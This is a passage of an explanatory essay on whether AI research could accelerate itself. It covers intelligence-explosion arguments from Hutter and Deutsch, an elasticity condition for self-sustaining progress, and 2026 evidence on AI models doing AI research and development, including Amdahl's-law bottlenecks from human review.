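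Hutter's 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence and considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the measure he devised with Legg, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions and limits in natural systems normally turn explosive growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

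Deutsch doesn't expect an intelligence explosion even after somebody builds an AGI. In the Sana interview he said that having AGIs would be like having more people, which is good but not revolutionary. A pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer waiting three years for satellite data would still wait three years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the question into one about measurable quantities. They define algorithmic efficiency by the amount of training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. For the loss that GPT-2 reached in 2019, that amount has since fallen by a factor of 700. Higher efficiency affects further improvement in two ways. It makes further improvements harder or easier to find, and it also makes AI systems more capable, so that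 they help more with the search. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computation, if

(effect of efficiency on further improvement) + (effect of capability on further improvement) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

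Suppose the three elasticities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and progress slows, with the growth rate of efficiency halving by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. If AI systems became more useful to researchers and the second elasticity rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.24, and a tenfold rise in efficiency would make its growth rate about 1.7 times higher. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first elasticity alone has been well below one, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

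Good's conclusion can therefore fail even if machines do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI systems might become very good at the narrow work of improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable tasks.

### AI systems doing AI research

On the evidence available in September 2026, AI progress doesn't yet meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research productivity would have to rise by at least 15 per cent for every point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From reported speed-ups of AI engineers, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is increasing. They call the calculation rough and don't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

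Anthropic's own reports support the same conclusion. *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

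The share of the work rose quickly, from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report says AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If writing code took half of the researchers' time and a model made it ten times faster, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the model wrote code instantly, the job would be only twice as fast unless the other half also sped up.

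Anthropic's figure suggests that the 9 per cent estimate may be too high. Epoch AI's index has recently grown by about 14 points a year, according to its September 2026 data insight. At 9 per cent a point, research productivity would more than triple in one year. The estimate and Anthropic's figure aren't strictly comparable, because the engineers reported on their own work and Anthropic described its research as a whole. But METR's criticism of surveys applies to estimates of this kind, and people who write code faster may overestimate how much the research has sped up.

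Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration in AI progress is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some regarded AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software. The report still recommends preparing now, because highly automated AI research could take governments by surprise.

Cunningham and colleagues list bottlenecks including computation for experiments, computation for training, data and human labour. Labour would be the constraint if AI agents could do only some parts of research, for instance because they lacked the taste to choose good problems. Deutsch thinks machines lack the ability to choose what to work on. If he is right, the effect of capability on further improvement will stop growing once agents do everything except make that choice, and researchers could see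 this in the data without first agreeing on what intelligence is.
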